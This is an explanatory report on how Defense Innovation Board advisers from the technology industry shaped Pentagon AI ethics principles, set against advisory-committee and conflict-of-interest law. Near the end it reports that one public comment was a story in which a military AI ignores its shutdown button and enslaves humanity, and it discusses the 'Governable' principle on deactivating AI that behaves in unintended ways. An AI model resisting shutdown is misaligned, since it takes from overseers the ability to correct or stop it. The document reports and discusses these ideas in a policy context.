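# How Technology Industry Advisers Shaped US Military AI Ethics Principles and Procurement

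## Who advises the Pentagon on technology, and how advice becomes a decision

The US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon), which the government has called the Department of War since 2025, takes much of its outside advice from federal advisory committees. These are groups with members from outside government that an agency sets up or uses to advise it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) requires them to have a charter, a balanced membership, and open meetings and records. Since 2016, executives and investors from technology companies have sat on several of these committees and advised the Pentagon on artificial intelligence (AI), hiring programmers and buying software. Some of that advice became policy, and the best-known example is the AI ethics principles that DoD adopted in February 2020, which grew out of the work of one committee, the Defense Innovation Board (DIB).

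Some of these advisers also worked for, or had invested in, companies that sell technology to the Pentagon. Supporters of the boards see them as an inexpensive way for the military to learn from people who build the technology, while critics say they let suppliers shape demand for their own products. Evaluating these views requires knowing who sat on the boards and who makes which decisions after a board votes.

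### Why the Pentagon went to Silicon Valley

Ash Carter, who became defense secretary in early 2015, explained in a lecture at Stanford University that April why he wanted partnerships with the technology sector. According to the Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation*, he traced the Global Positioning System, Apple's voice assistant Siri and Google's self-driving cars back to military projects and contests. He said the department still paid for half of all federal research and development, about $72 billion that year. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) record Raj Shah, who ran the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, saying that government had funded 75 percent of all research and development in 1965 and now funded around 20 percent. Together, the two men's figures imply that the Pentagon paid for roughly a tenth of all research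 and development.

Carter also worried about who else could buy the technologies that the US military used to target cruise missiles and jam air defenses, which were on sale to the highest bidder. The Pentagon itself bought slowly. At the 2017 meeting Enrique Oti, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, said that DoD took 105 months on average to deploy software, and a board member described a Navy ship whose control computers had moved from Windows 98 to Windows XP only a few months before the board visited. People in defense call the gap between a promising research program and equipment in soldiers' hands the "valley of death". Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) lists complaints about this gap among the key reasons for the DIB's creation.

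Carter's first response was the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), which he announced in the Stanford lecture. This outpost would scout for new technology in Silicon Valley and help start-ups find work with the military. He spoke of wanting to "rebuild bridges" to the industry. The advisory board came a year later and brought the industry's leaders into the Pentagon to comment on how it was run.

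### The Defense Innovation Board and its older neighbors

Carter announced the board on 2 March 2016 and made Eric Schmidt its chair. Schmidt was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and had been Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. He already sat on the president's council of science and technology advisers, as Reisinger (2016) noted in *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt Will School Pentagon on Innovation*. Carter and Schmidt were to select the board's members jointly, according to the Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016).

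The same statement confined the board to subjects "deeply familiar to Silicon Valley companies", such as rapid prototyping, data analysis, and mobile and cloud applications, and excluded military operations and strategy. The charter that DoD filed six weeks later did not repeat that restriction. By July 2017, members were preparing to contribute to the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main planning document, and Schmidt suggested modeling war games between the United States and China over the next twenty years.

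The Defense Innovation Advisory Board's *Charter* (2016) gave the board, soon renamed the Defense Innovation Board, a broad remit over organization, process, business concepts and uses of technology. It allowed 15 members, and an amendment that December raised the limit to 20. Members needed a record of running large private organizations, bringing new technology into large organizations, developing new technology, or some combination of these, but the charter did not require knowledge of the armed forces.

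In July 2016 DoD News' *Secretary Carter Names Additional Members of Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016) gave the first full list. Seven of the fifteen came from companies:

- Schmidt, and Milo Medin, a vice president at Google;
- Jeff Bezos, chief executive of Amazon;
- Marne Levine, chief operating officer of Instagram;
- Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner in the venture capital firm Greylock;
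- Michael McQuade, a senior vice president of the aerospace manufacturer United Technologies;
- Danny Hillis, a computer designer and co-founder of Applied Invention.

The other eight came from universities, research institutes and nonprofits. They included the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and William McRaven, a retired admiral who had led US special operations forces and was the only career officer of the fifteen. The list mixed "current and prospective" members because an appointment was complete only after onboarding at the Pentagon, so it is better evidence of whom Carter wanted than of who ended up serving.

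Members serve unpaid for terms of one to four years as special government employees, who are part-time or temporary federal officials under an adapted set of ethics rules. Each must offer their own best judgment and not represent any particular point of view, which is demanding for someone who runs a company with its own positions.

DoD already had three boards of this type. The Defense Science Board has up to 40 authorities on science, technology, manufacturing and military buying. Under its *DSB Charter*, they take on specific tasks from the department's leaders. The Defense Policy Board advises on strategy and long-range defense policy, and the Defense Business Board passes on management practices from the private sector. The Defense Innovation Board's *Charter* (2016), as amended that December, gave the chairs of all three non-voting seats on the board but barred them from its deliberations.

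### From a vote to a contract

Under the federal statute on advisory committees, committees exist "solely for advisory functions" unless a law or the president provides otherwise. Only the president or a federal officer may decide what to do about their reports. Under the Defense Innovation Board's first charter, the secretary and deputy secretary of defense likewise "may act upon" its advice. A recommendation therefore depends on a series of decisions by other people, any of which can stop it.

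Defense secretaries and Congress have both set questions for the Defense Innovation Board (DIB). In 2016 Carter gave the members a broad brief, and they filled it by touring bases, ships and headquarters. Later the questions became narrower. In October 2022 Lloyd Austin, defense secretary from 2021, assigned two, one on the Pentagon's relationship with investment capital and one on its coming science and technology strategy, according to Breaking Defense's *Defense Innovation Board to tackle Pentagon's investment strategy, inform S&T design* (2022). Hoffman, the venture investor, commented that private investors needed some idea of what DoD would look like as a customer. The DIB's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) include votes on two tasks that Congress had set in the annual defense authorization act, one on software training and management and one on a new official to recruit digital talent.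 In 2026 DoD merged the DIB with the Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, which under its *Charter* (2026) works only on written tasks from senior officials.

A subcommittee then drafts an answer, but it must submit the draft to the full board and cannot send it directly to the department. The board debates the draft and votes on it in a meeting that is normally open to the public. Members of the DIB introduced its twelfth recommendation, on collecting and sharing military data, in January 2017, discussed it again in April, and passed it unanimously in July with eight of them taking part. Before the vote, Schmidt asked whether the plan required a cloud computing service. McQuade replied that a large, coherent system would eventually need one, though the military could store data locally in many places.

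The board's vote is not binding. A secretary who agrees with it tells officials to carry it out, typically in a signed memorandum, and one who disagrees can ignore it. *Carter to Implement 3 Recommendations from Defense Innovation Board* (Pellerin, 2016) reports that on 28 October 2016, before the board had formally voted, Secretary Carter announced he would act on three of its eleven interim recommendations. DoD would recruit more computer scientists, invest in machine learning through prize contests and a "virtual center of excellence", and appoint a chief innovation officer. *Advisory Board Approves 11 DoD Innovation Recommendations* (Ferdinando, 2017) dates the vote to 9 January 2017, eleven days before Carter's administration left office. An eager secretary can therefore make a decision before the public vote that was meant to inform it.

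The next step is a directive or a new office, and the proposal for a chief innovation officer stalled there. It had been the board's first recommendation, and Carter had ordered it. But Congress had meanwhile passed a law dividing the Pentagon's top technology and buying job in two, and one of the new under secretaries would serve as chief technology officer. FedScoop's *What will happen to the plans for a chief innovation officer* reported conflicting accounts in April 2017. Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, spoke of "a bit of a pause" while the new secretary, James Mattis, reviewed everything, but Schmidt told reporters that he had heard it was "full speed ahead". Marcuse's account was more accurate. By July, Federal News Network reported, Mattis had left the question to a deputy secretary whom the Senate had not yet confirmed. The board had also voted for an AI center, on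 the same list of recommendations, and that proposal fared better with the same officials, who asked for a detailed plan.

An office also needs money, which Congress controls. The Defense Innovation Board had none to hand out. Its amended charter of December 2016 estimated its running costs at about $1.5 million a year, for travel, meetings and contract support.

Companies enter the process formally only after that. A program office writes a solicitation describing what it wants to buy, and a contracting officer chooses a supplier and signs the contract. Advisers have no role in either step. The Defense Innovation Board's *Charter* (2020) says that the board is "not established to advise on individual DoD procurements", a clause absent in 2016. Some deals go through DIUx, since renamed the Defense Innovation Unit. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, counted 450 prototype awards made by the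 unit's officials in fiscal years 2016 through 2023. The unit reported that 51 percent of completed prototypes went on to production.

In practice, advice can skip most of these steps. In late October 2016 the board visited an air operations center in Qatar, where four people planned the refueling of 250 to 300 fighter aircraft with a spreadsheet and a whiteboard. Shah called Oti, who already had seed money, and then support from Air Combat Command, to redesign the software in such centers. Oti assigned six Air Force programmers to build the tool with a company, Pivotal Labs, which also trained them. The tool was in use within 120 days and cost about $1.5 million. Oti estimated that it paid for itself in a week because planners scheduled fewer tanker flights, which cost about $200,000 each. The board was alarmed by what it saw but took no vote on the tool. Air Force officers made the decision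 and paid for it. No Pivotal executive was on Carter's list of members.

At the same 2017 meeting, Marcuse mentioned a looser arrangement in which some people from "the Board's teams" sat on the executive steering group of Project Maven and could give "ongoing rapid input". Maven was the Pentagon's first large program to apply computer vision to operational data. It is unclear whether he meant board members or their staff. Either way, this advice involved no public debate or vote, and it leaves much less of a record of its influence.

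### Three levels of evidence

Claims about the advisers' influence rest on evidence of quite different strength, and it helps to give each level a name.

**Adopted text** means that an official document repeats the advisers' wording, or follows it closely enough to compare side by side. This is the strongest level, but it depends on dates. Carter said in October 2016 that he wanted to make computer science "a core competency of the department". The second recommendation in the Defense Innovation Board's *Fact Sheet on Recommendations for the Public Meeting on January 9, 2017* (2017) uses almost the same phrase. But the fact sheet came ten weeks after the speech, so the match alone doesn't show who borrowed from whom.

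**Official credit** means that officials or documents name the advisers as a source of a decision. Examples are Carter's announcement of the three recommendations and Oti's story about Qatar. But officials have their own reasons for giving credit. Carter had picked the board, and he said he wanted his innovations to keep their momentum under later secretaries. Praise from famous outsiders would help with that. Some of the advice also endorsed what he was already doing. The seventh recommendation, for example, was to invest more in DIUx and the Defense Digital Service, both of which Carter had set up in 2015. Tallies of success have a similar problem. At a public meeting in January 2025, the Defense Innovation Board (2025) reported that DoD had implemented 40 percent of the board's initial recommendations by the end of 2024. The board made this count itself, and it includes no estimate of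 how many of those changes DoD would have made anyway.

**Private gain** means that an adviser's company won business, or an adviser's investment rose in value, after the advice. It is often the easiest level to document, because contracts and share prices are public, and it attracts the most attention. By itself, it does not prove that DoD adopted an adviser's text or that officials credited the advice. For example, the tenth recommendation of January 2017 urged DoD to move quickly to industry standards "such as cloud computing". Google and Amazon both sold cloud computing, Google had two executives on the board, and DoD listed Amazon's chief executive as a member. If either company then won a Pentagon cloud contract, the recommendation might have been the cause. But the Pentagon had reason to buy cloud services whatever the board advised, since large companies were already doing so, and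 a general push towards the cloud would help every seller, including Microsoft, which had nobody on the 2016 list. Carter also chose people because they ran the most successful technology companies, and those companies were likely to win contracts with or without a seat on a board. Showing influence would require further evidence, such as a requirement in the solicitation that came from the board's text, or an official who recalled an adviser's intervention.

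Advisers can also change policy without earning anything from it. The eighth recommendation was that DoD should hold the source code of every system built specially for it and have the right to modify it, which would reduce software suppliers' leverage over the military.

Private gain still matters because it shows where an adviser had a motive. It also matters legally, because a conflict of interest depends on the financial stake an official holds when taking part in a matter, whether or not their advice changed the outcome.

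## The rules on openness and conflicts of interest

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) governs the Pentagon's outside advisers as a committee and deals mainly with openness, while the federal ethics laws apply to each member and deal mainly with money. A committee can fully comply with FACA while one of its members commits a crime under the ethics laws, because holding open meetings and publishing agendas doesn't address members' shareholdings. Once the government begins a purchase, further rules protect competition between suppliers.

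### What FACA requires

The General Services Administration (GSA) writes the detailed regulations under FACA, which form part 102-3 of title 41 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover about 1,000 committees, according to GSA's *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes*. GSA rewrote them in December 2025 to carry out two of President Trump's orders on deregulation. The aim was to remove whatever the statute did not require, according to GSA's *Federal Management Regulation* (2025). The core duties survived because they come from the statute.

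Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), a committee may not meet until its agency has filed a charter. The charter sets out the committee's purpose, its expected costs and the expertise its members need. Before creating a committee on its own authority, as DoD did with the DIB, an agency must state in writing that the committee is essential to its work and that the advice is not available elsewhere in government. A committee created this way ends after two years unless the agency renews it, and the agency can change the terms at each renewal.

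The vaguest duty is the statute's requirement that membership be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The regulations advise agencies to work out whom the committee's recommendations might affect and then search widely for members, but they set no quotas and do not define "point of view". Carter's 2016 list was split almost evenly between companies and other institutions, so it looks balanced by employer. It may look less balanced when members are grouped by their views on the military buying more commercial technology, since a Google executive and a computer science professor could easily agree on that. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce the duty. The Fifth Circuit held in 1999 that they could. The Ninth Circuit declined to enforce it in a 2008 case about trade committees because it found no workable standard to apply.

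Each committee also has a designated federal officer, a government employee who calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda, stays for the whole session and can end it. This keeps members from turning a board into a lobbying group, but it also gives the Pentagon considerable control over what its outside critics discuss. The regulations therefore require agency heads to have procedures that protect the committee's advice from improper influence by special interests and by the officials who appoint the members.

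The agency must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, at least seven days ahead. The minimum was 15 days when the DIB wrote its AI ethics principles. Anyone may attend an open meeting and submit a written statement, but the public may speak only if the agency's guidelines allow it. The committee must keep detailed minutes of who attended, what they discussed and what they resolved, and its chair must certify them within 90 days. People can get the records without filing a Freedom of Information Act request. Researchers know about Schmidt's question on cloud computing before the July 2017 vote because of minutes like these.

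The regulations recommend, but do not require, that agencies post each committee's charter, roster, minutes and reports on a public website.

Much of the Pentagon's business is secret, and FACA allows advisory committees to close all or part of a meeting. The designated federal officer must apply to the head of the agency and cite an exemption in the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on open meetings. One exemption covers properly classified defense information, and another covers trade secrets. The public notice must give the reason for closure. The committee must still keep minutes and, at least once a year, issue a summary of what it did in closed meetings. The public therefore learns that a closed meeting took place and roughly why, but seldom what the committee advised.

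### What a committee can do in private

Members may meet privately to gather information or do research, even on unclassified matters, as long as they save their deliberation for a public meeting. A trip such as the DIB's visit to the air operations center in Qatar fits this exception. Learning about a problem is hard to separate from discussing what to do about it, though, and the designated federal officer is the only official sure to be monitoring the difference.

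FACA generally does not apply to a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee, so a few members can draft a recommendation in private. If the full committee then adopts the draft without further deliberation, the subcommittee's meetings should have been open. In practice, outsiders can judge whether the committee deliberated only by how much its members discuss the draft, and a short discussion may mean either that they approved it without scrutiny or that they all agreed.

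Officials can avoid FACA entirely by asking for individual opinions. For example, none of the duties applies if a defense secretary invites ten chief executives to a roundtable and asks each for a personal view. The exception does not cover small groups of experts who meet regularly and make collective recommendations. Some disputes over whether FACA covers a group go to court. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that it applied to the National Security Commission on AI, and the 2026 lawsuit over Project Meridian involves the same question.

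### Advisers as temporary officials

Like the DIB's members, most experts on advisory committees are special government employees. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2021), they may serve for no more than 130 days in any 365. Congress created the category in 1962 because the ordinary conflict-of-interest laws made it hard for the government to bring in people from private life temporarily. For example, a regular official may not take a salary from a company for doing government work. That ban does not apply to special government employees, so a Google vice president could sit on the DIB and stay on Google's payroll.

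Senior officials must file public financial reports, but these advisers, as unpaid committee members, must file confidential ones. The confidential report lists assets, debts and outside jobs but does not give the value of each asset. The agency's ethics officials check it for conflicts of interest.

Some committee members are not government employees of any kind. A "representative" speaks for an outside group, such as an industry or a trade union, and is expected to be partial. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules across the executive branch, explains in *Appointment to Advisory Committee as "Representative" versus SGE* (2003) that special government employees are subject to many of those rules and representatives are not. Two people from the same company, sitting on two committees, can therefore have quite different duties. This gives agencies a reason to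 use the wrong label, and GAO found in 2004 that some were appointing people as representatives when they wanted independent expert advice. The confusion dates back at least to 1989, when *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees*, a study for ACUS, the federal agency that examines administrative procedure, noted "significant semantic problems" in the subject.

### The crime of taking part

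The central ethics rule is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. Officials, including special government employees, may not take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" if they know that it will have a direct and predictable effect on their finances. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner or an employer count as the official's own. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the rule can apply even when a board only makes recommendations. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was willful.

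Section 208 is meant to protect the government from apparent conflicts of interest as well as actual ones, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose*. But it applies only to a "particular matter", which means deliberations, decisions and actions that focus on specific people or companies, or on a "discrete and identifiable class" of them. It does not apply to broad policy for a large and diverse group, whatever the official owns. For example, an agriculture regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies is a particular matter, but an official who owns a large stake in a meat packer may work freely on a change to the health and safety rules for every employer in the United States.

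Particular matters come in two types, and the exemptions depend on which type is involved. A matter "involving specific parties", such as a contract, claim or investigation, concerns identified people or companies. A matter "of general applicability", such as the meat-packing regulation, affects a class without singling out anyone in it.

### Exemptions and waivers

Congress allowed the Office of Government Ethics to exempt interests that are too remote or too small to affect an official's work. The office first used this power across the whole executive branch in a 1996 rule (Federal Register, 1996). One exemption, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, is especially useful to company executives. It lets special government employees on a FACA committee take part in a matter of general applicability that affects their employer, as long as it affects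 the employer only as one member of the class. For example, a chemist whose company is developing an AIDS vaccine may help write standards for AIDS vaccine trials, since the standards will apply to every company in the field. In its guidance for committee members, the Department of Health and Human Services calls this the most significant exception open to them.

The exemption covers a member's job but not stock in the employer. The regulation includes an example close to the Pentagon's boards. An engineer at a major defense contractor joins a DoD committee that is developing concepts for the next generation of laser-guided missiles, and owns $20,000 of the contractor's stock. The job is no obstacle to taking part, but the stock is, unless the engineer gets a waiver or the holding is small enough for a separate exemption. That exemption has these limits, which apply to the combined holdings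 of the official, a spouse and minor children:

| Type of matter | Most the household may hold |
|---|---|
| Specific parties, and the companies are parties | $15,000 in all the companies together |
| Specific parties, and the companies are affected without being parties | $25,000 in all the affected companies together |
| General applicability | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all the affected companies |

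The engineer could hold $20,000 of the contractor's stock and still take part in a matter of general applicability, provided the stock is publicly traded. That holding would be too large if the committee were comparing the contractor's bid with a rival's. An official whose stock rises above the limit partway through a matter has to sell the excess, get a waiver or withdraw from the matter.

The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the lowest limit from $5,000 to $15,000, but inflation has since offset much of the increase. These are tiny amounts for a technology executive with years of stock awards. The limits also apply only to publicly traded securities, as the office's guide to different types of assets repeats, so shares in a private start-up are not exempt, however small the stake. Holdings of any size in diversified mutual funds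 are exempt, but only if the funds are registered investment companies, which venture capital funds normally are not.

If no exemption applies, the member can recuse themselves from the matter, sell the asset, or ask for a waiver. An agency can give a waiver to any official if it decides that the financial interest is not large enough to be likely to affect the person's integrity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* lists further factors for that decision, including how sensitive the matter is and whether the agency could adjust the person's duties. Committee members can also get a waiver under a more generous test, if the official who appoints them certifies in writing that the need for their services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest. Even a large interest need not rule someone out under this test if the agency needs the person badly enough. The public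 can ask for copies of waivers, though agencies may remove confidential financial details.

### Rules that protect a tender

The Procurement Integrity Act applies once a competition for a contract begins. It bars officials and people who advise the government on a purchase from disclosing a company's bid or the government's notes on choosing a supplier before the contract is awarded. It also bars anyone from knowingly obtaining this information before the award. An adviser who owns no shares in any bidder still violates the Act by passing one company's prices to another during that period.

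The rules on organizational conflicts of interest apply to companies that have written the specification for a contract they want to win, gained inside information through earlier government work, or would have to judge their own products. The contracting officer must avoid or reduce such conflicts, if necessary by excluding the company. Because the rules mainly concern companies that the government pays to do a job, they are hard to apply to an executive who gives unpaid advice as an individual, even if the advice ends up in a specification that suits the executive's company.

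### One board member, three discussions

Ruth Calder, a hypothetical member of a Pentagon advisory board, is a vice president at a large cloud company and serves on the board as a special government employee. She has also invested in a venture capital fund that owns part of a private start-up that makes image-recognition software for drones. Ethics officials would normally treat her as having a financial interest in both the fund and the start-up.

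The board first debates AI ethics, specifically whether all military AI should be reliable and open to human control. Such principles would apply to every part of DoD and to suppliers ranging from shipbuilders to software firms. This is almost certainly broad policy, so section 208 does not apply and Calder may speak and vote. She doesn't need a waiver and doesn't have to tell the audience about the start-up.

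The answer could change during the same meeting. Suppose someone proposes that DoD should buy image-recognition software for drones only from companies that have passed a particular test. That would affect a small class of suppliers, including the start-up. The exemption for jobs would not cover Calder because her interest is an investment, and the exemption for small shareholdings would not cover her because the start-up is private. She would have to leave the discussion unless she had a waiver. Section 208 applies only to interests that officials know about, so she would commit no crime if the fund had never told her what it owned, though most venture funds do tell their investors.

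The next item, whether DoD should move its data to commercial cloud services, is harder to classify. An ethics lawyer might call it broad policy, since it would affect nearly every military office and many kinds of supplier, or a matter of general applicability, since cloud companies are an identifiable class. Calder may take part either way, as long as her employer is affected like the rest of the industry. If only two or three companies could meet the proposed security standard and hers was one of them, she would probably have to withdraw. In a similar example in the regulation, an official on leave from a university may not help design grants for jet propulsion research because the university is one of the very few that could win them.

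If Calder also owned $300,000 of her employer's stock, she could stay for a discussion of broad policy but would need a waiver for a matter of general applicability. A cautious ethics official would ask her to leave or get the waiver, though one could argue for letting her stay without it. The effect on the start-up, which rents its computing power from cloud companies, is probably too remote to count.

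Finally, somebody raises a single cloud tender in which Calder's employer is bidding. The exemption for jobs does not apply because the tender involves specific parties. The limits on small shareholdings are irrelevant because her employer's interest disqualifies her even if she owns no stock. She must take no part unless she gets a waiver, which is possible in theory but would be hard to defend. She should also leave the room, because she could violate the Procurement Integrity Act if she heard about a rival's bid and passed it on. A board under a charter like the DIB's of 2020, which ruled out advice on individual procurements, should not be discussing the tender at all.

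### What critics say the rules miss

Calder could most easily join the broadest of the three discussions, and critics of the rules see a problem there. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in December 2022 about Eric Schmidt, who had chaired both the DIB and the National Security Commission on AI. The commission had recommended in 2021 raising federal spending on AI to $32 billion a year by 2026. *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022), published by Warren's office, claims that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in companies focused on AI. Warren argued in the letter that his investments and the lack of public disclosure created "the appearance" that the boards were a tool for "influence-peddling and profiteering".

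Recommending more federal spending on AI can look like a conflict of interest without breaking the rules. The money would benefit universities, laboratories, chipmakers and software companies of all kinds, so the recommendation is probably broad policy, which an adviser with large AI investments could legally recommend. Warren's complaint is therefore partly about the law itself. Such advice can also be worth far more to an investor than one contract, because it increases the whole market.

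Secrecy is another complaint. The public can read what Calder said in an open meeting but not the form that lists her investments. The general ethics rules don't normally require officials to put a recusal in writing, so her silence during a discussion might mean that she had recused herself or had nothing to add. Warren's Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, which she and Representative Pramila Jayapal reintroduced in December 2020, would make agencies publish ethics and recusal information for committee members. Her Department of Defense Ethics and Anti-Corruption Act of May 2022 would limit contractors' influence on the military and require more openness about their dealings with it. Both bills lapsed at the end of the Congress in which she introduced them.

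Enforcement is also weak. The agency that wants the advice also appoints the members, checks their finances and grants their waivers. Only the Justice Department can prosecute under section 208, and it brings few such cases. Part 102-3 of the Code of Federal Regulations creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so people who sue have to rely on the statutes. There is little sign that the rules will tighten soon. The Office of Government Ethics' *Public Participation Opportunities*, which tracks the office's rulemaking, listed no change to the section 208 exemptions in August 2026. Its newest entry was a July rule that excuses some career employees from ethics reporting.

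Defenders of the present rules reply that stricter ones would drive experts away. Congress had the same worry when it created special government employees in 1962, and that worry underlies the waiver test for committee members. The argument is strongest against extending section 208 to broad policy. Calder knows cloud computing from her job, and a rule barring her from every discussion that might affect her industry would also exclude most people who currently build the technology. The Pentagon would have to rely on retired executives, academics and its own staff. Many of them know a great deal, but the Pentagon could already consult them before Carter went to Silicon Valley.

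Some evidence comes from the Food and Drug Administration. In 2007 Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the agency could give to members of its advisory committees, then removed the cap in 2012 after complaints that it made seats hard to fill. But those committees mostly review individual drugs, where a company's stake is obvious and qualified specialists can be few. A board that gives general advice on software can choose from a much larger pool.

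The argument is weaker against publishing recusals, because doing so would not bar anyone from serving. Senior executives and directors of public companies already report their holdings of company stock to the securities regulator. Venture investors would give up more privacy, since they may not want rivals to know which start-ups they have backed, and some might refuse to serve. But start-up stakes are also currently the hardest interests for outsiders to find.

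## The Defense Innovation Board writes the AI ethics principles, 2018 to 2020

### Project Maven and the request to the board

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team to apply commercial AI to the video that military drones collect. Google joined as a subcontractor. Officials said the software would only lighten analysts' workload. But according to Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019), they acknowledged that the ultimate goal was to help the military do its job better, which sometimes means finding and killing people.

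By May 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees had signed a petition asking the company to stop this work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use*, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also promised never to develop AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, according to Klare (2019) in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*.

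Klare writes that defense leaders knew they would need Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more refusals of this kind. In July 2018 they asked the DIB to propose ethics principles for military AI. Klare credits the request to Defense Secretary James Mattis, but Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, told Defense One that the demand came chiefly from Dana Deasy, DoD's chief information officer, with Mattis's "full and enthusiastic" support. In both accounts, the Pentagon rather than its advisers chose the subject.

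The principles addressed a gap in DoD policy. DoD's main policy on autonomy was a 2012 directive that covered only weapons, so it had little bearing on software like Maven's, which sorted images for analysts. Even for weapons, it requires designers only to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when people use them. That is looser than Defense One's description of the directive as giving a human a veto over anything an autonomous system might do in combat. Paul Scharre, who had written a book on autonomous weapons, told Defense One that DoD lacked a policy on AI across the range of its missions.

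The request put board members with ties to Google in the odd position of helping the Pentagon answer objections from Google's own staff. Eric Schmidt, the chair, had run Google and still advised its parent company, and Milo Medin was a Google vice president.

### Fifteen months of consultation

Schmidt gave the job to the board's Science and Technology Subcommittee. Michael McQuade, who had left United Technologies to become vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the work to the full board. Heather Roff, a researcher who had written briefing papers on human control for delegates at international arms talks, joined as an outside expert. Roff and the subcommittee's members did the writing, according to the supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019).

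In August 2018 DoD formed a working group to help the board. The group met monthly and drew on about 25 organizations, including the armed services and their lawyers, as well as officials from partner countries. The board also planned three closed sessions with experts, each paired with an open session where anyone could speak. The first two sessions were due at Harvard in January 2019, but a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the Federal Register. The board could not publish the notice that FACA requires, so it canceled the open session and met only with the experts. It held both open and closed sessions at Carnegie Mellon in March and at Stanford in April.

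The board named 38 attendees at the closed sessions. About ten of them worked for companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the others were academics or worked for research institutes, and a few openly opposed military AI. Marta Kosmyna represented the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, and Neil Davison came from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Klare also attended, as did Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who later became one of the principles' sharpest critics. The board said that taking part did not mean endorsing the result.

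At the open session at Stanford, Mira Lane, Microsoft's director of ethics and society, urged the board to consider how AI would affect soldiers' lives and where an international arms race would lead, according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics*. Others sent written comments, which ran to almost 200 pages. Several of those in the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019) asked for firm limits. The Arms Control Association wanted guidelines to state "without exception" that human operators must have practical control over AI-equipped weapons, and wanted such weapons to disarm or return to base if they lost contact with their operators. It also wanted a rule that AI may never decide to launch a nuclear attack. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, argued that smarter weapons could spare civilians without full autonomy, for instance by not firing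 at the wrong target, and that countries could restrict autonomous weapons as they had restricted chemical ones.

Other writers worried about different things. Brian Michelson, from the private sector, thought an overcautious approach to research would create the greater danger in the next war. Monique Kuykendoll Quarterman, a consultant, objected that the board seemed to have no members of Hispanic or African descent. An engineering manager at Snap sent a short story in which a military AI ignores its shutdown button and enslaves humanity.

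To test the board's draft, staff interviewed commanders and turned their questions into battle scenarios, Marcuse told Defense One. The board also held a classified "red team" session to look for weaknesses and a tabletop exercise that applied the principles to realistic policy decisions. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians cross-examined the draft. The board wrote that their comments helped it protect the ethical use of AI "without compromising mission effectiveness", but it did not list the resulting changes. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the officers' requests with the final text, as they can with the public's.

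The board cut its 25 draft principles to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*.

### Two versions of the text

The Defense Innovation Board met at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. Its minutes record that all twelve members who voted, five of them by telephone, were in favor of the AI principles. The agenda allowed half an hour for the principles. Members of the public could speak for two minutes each, but only after the vote, and board members were not allowed to reply. "This is our proposal to them, this is not their policy," Schmidt said of the Pentagon, according to FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense*.

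On 24 February 2020, DoD announced that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had adopted five AI ethics principles as policy. The labels were the same as the board's, but every sentence had changed. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that lawyers had made most of the changes and that the new text kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*.

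| Principle | The board, October 2019 | DoD, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" should exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the development, deployment, use "and outcomes" of AI | "DoD personnel" will exercise appropriate "judgment and care" and remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | DoD should "avoid" unintended bias, in combat or non-combat systems, that would inadvertently harm people | DoD will "minimize" unintended bias |
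| Traceable | AI engineering should be advanced enough that "technical experts" understand DoD's systems | DoD will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel" understand it |
| Reliable | Each system should have a defined "domain of use", with tests of its safety, security and "robustness" | Each system will have defined "uses", with tests of its safety, security and "effectiveness" |
| Governable | Systems should allow for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if they show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | DoD will have "the ability to disengage or deactivate" systems that show "unintended behavior" |

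In all five principles, DoD replaced "should" with "will", which turned advice into a commitment.

### Human judgment and bias

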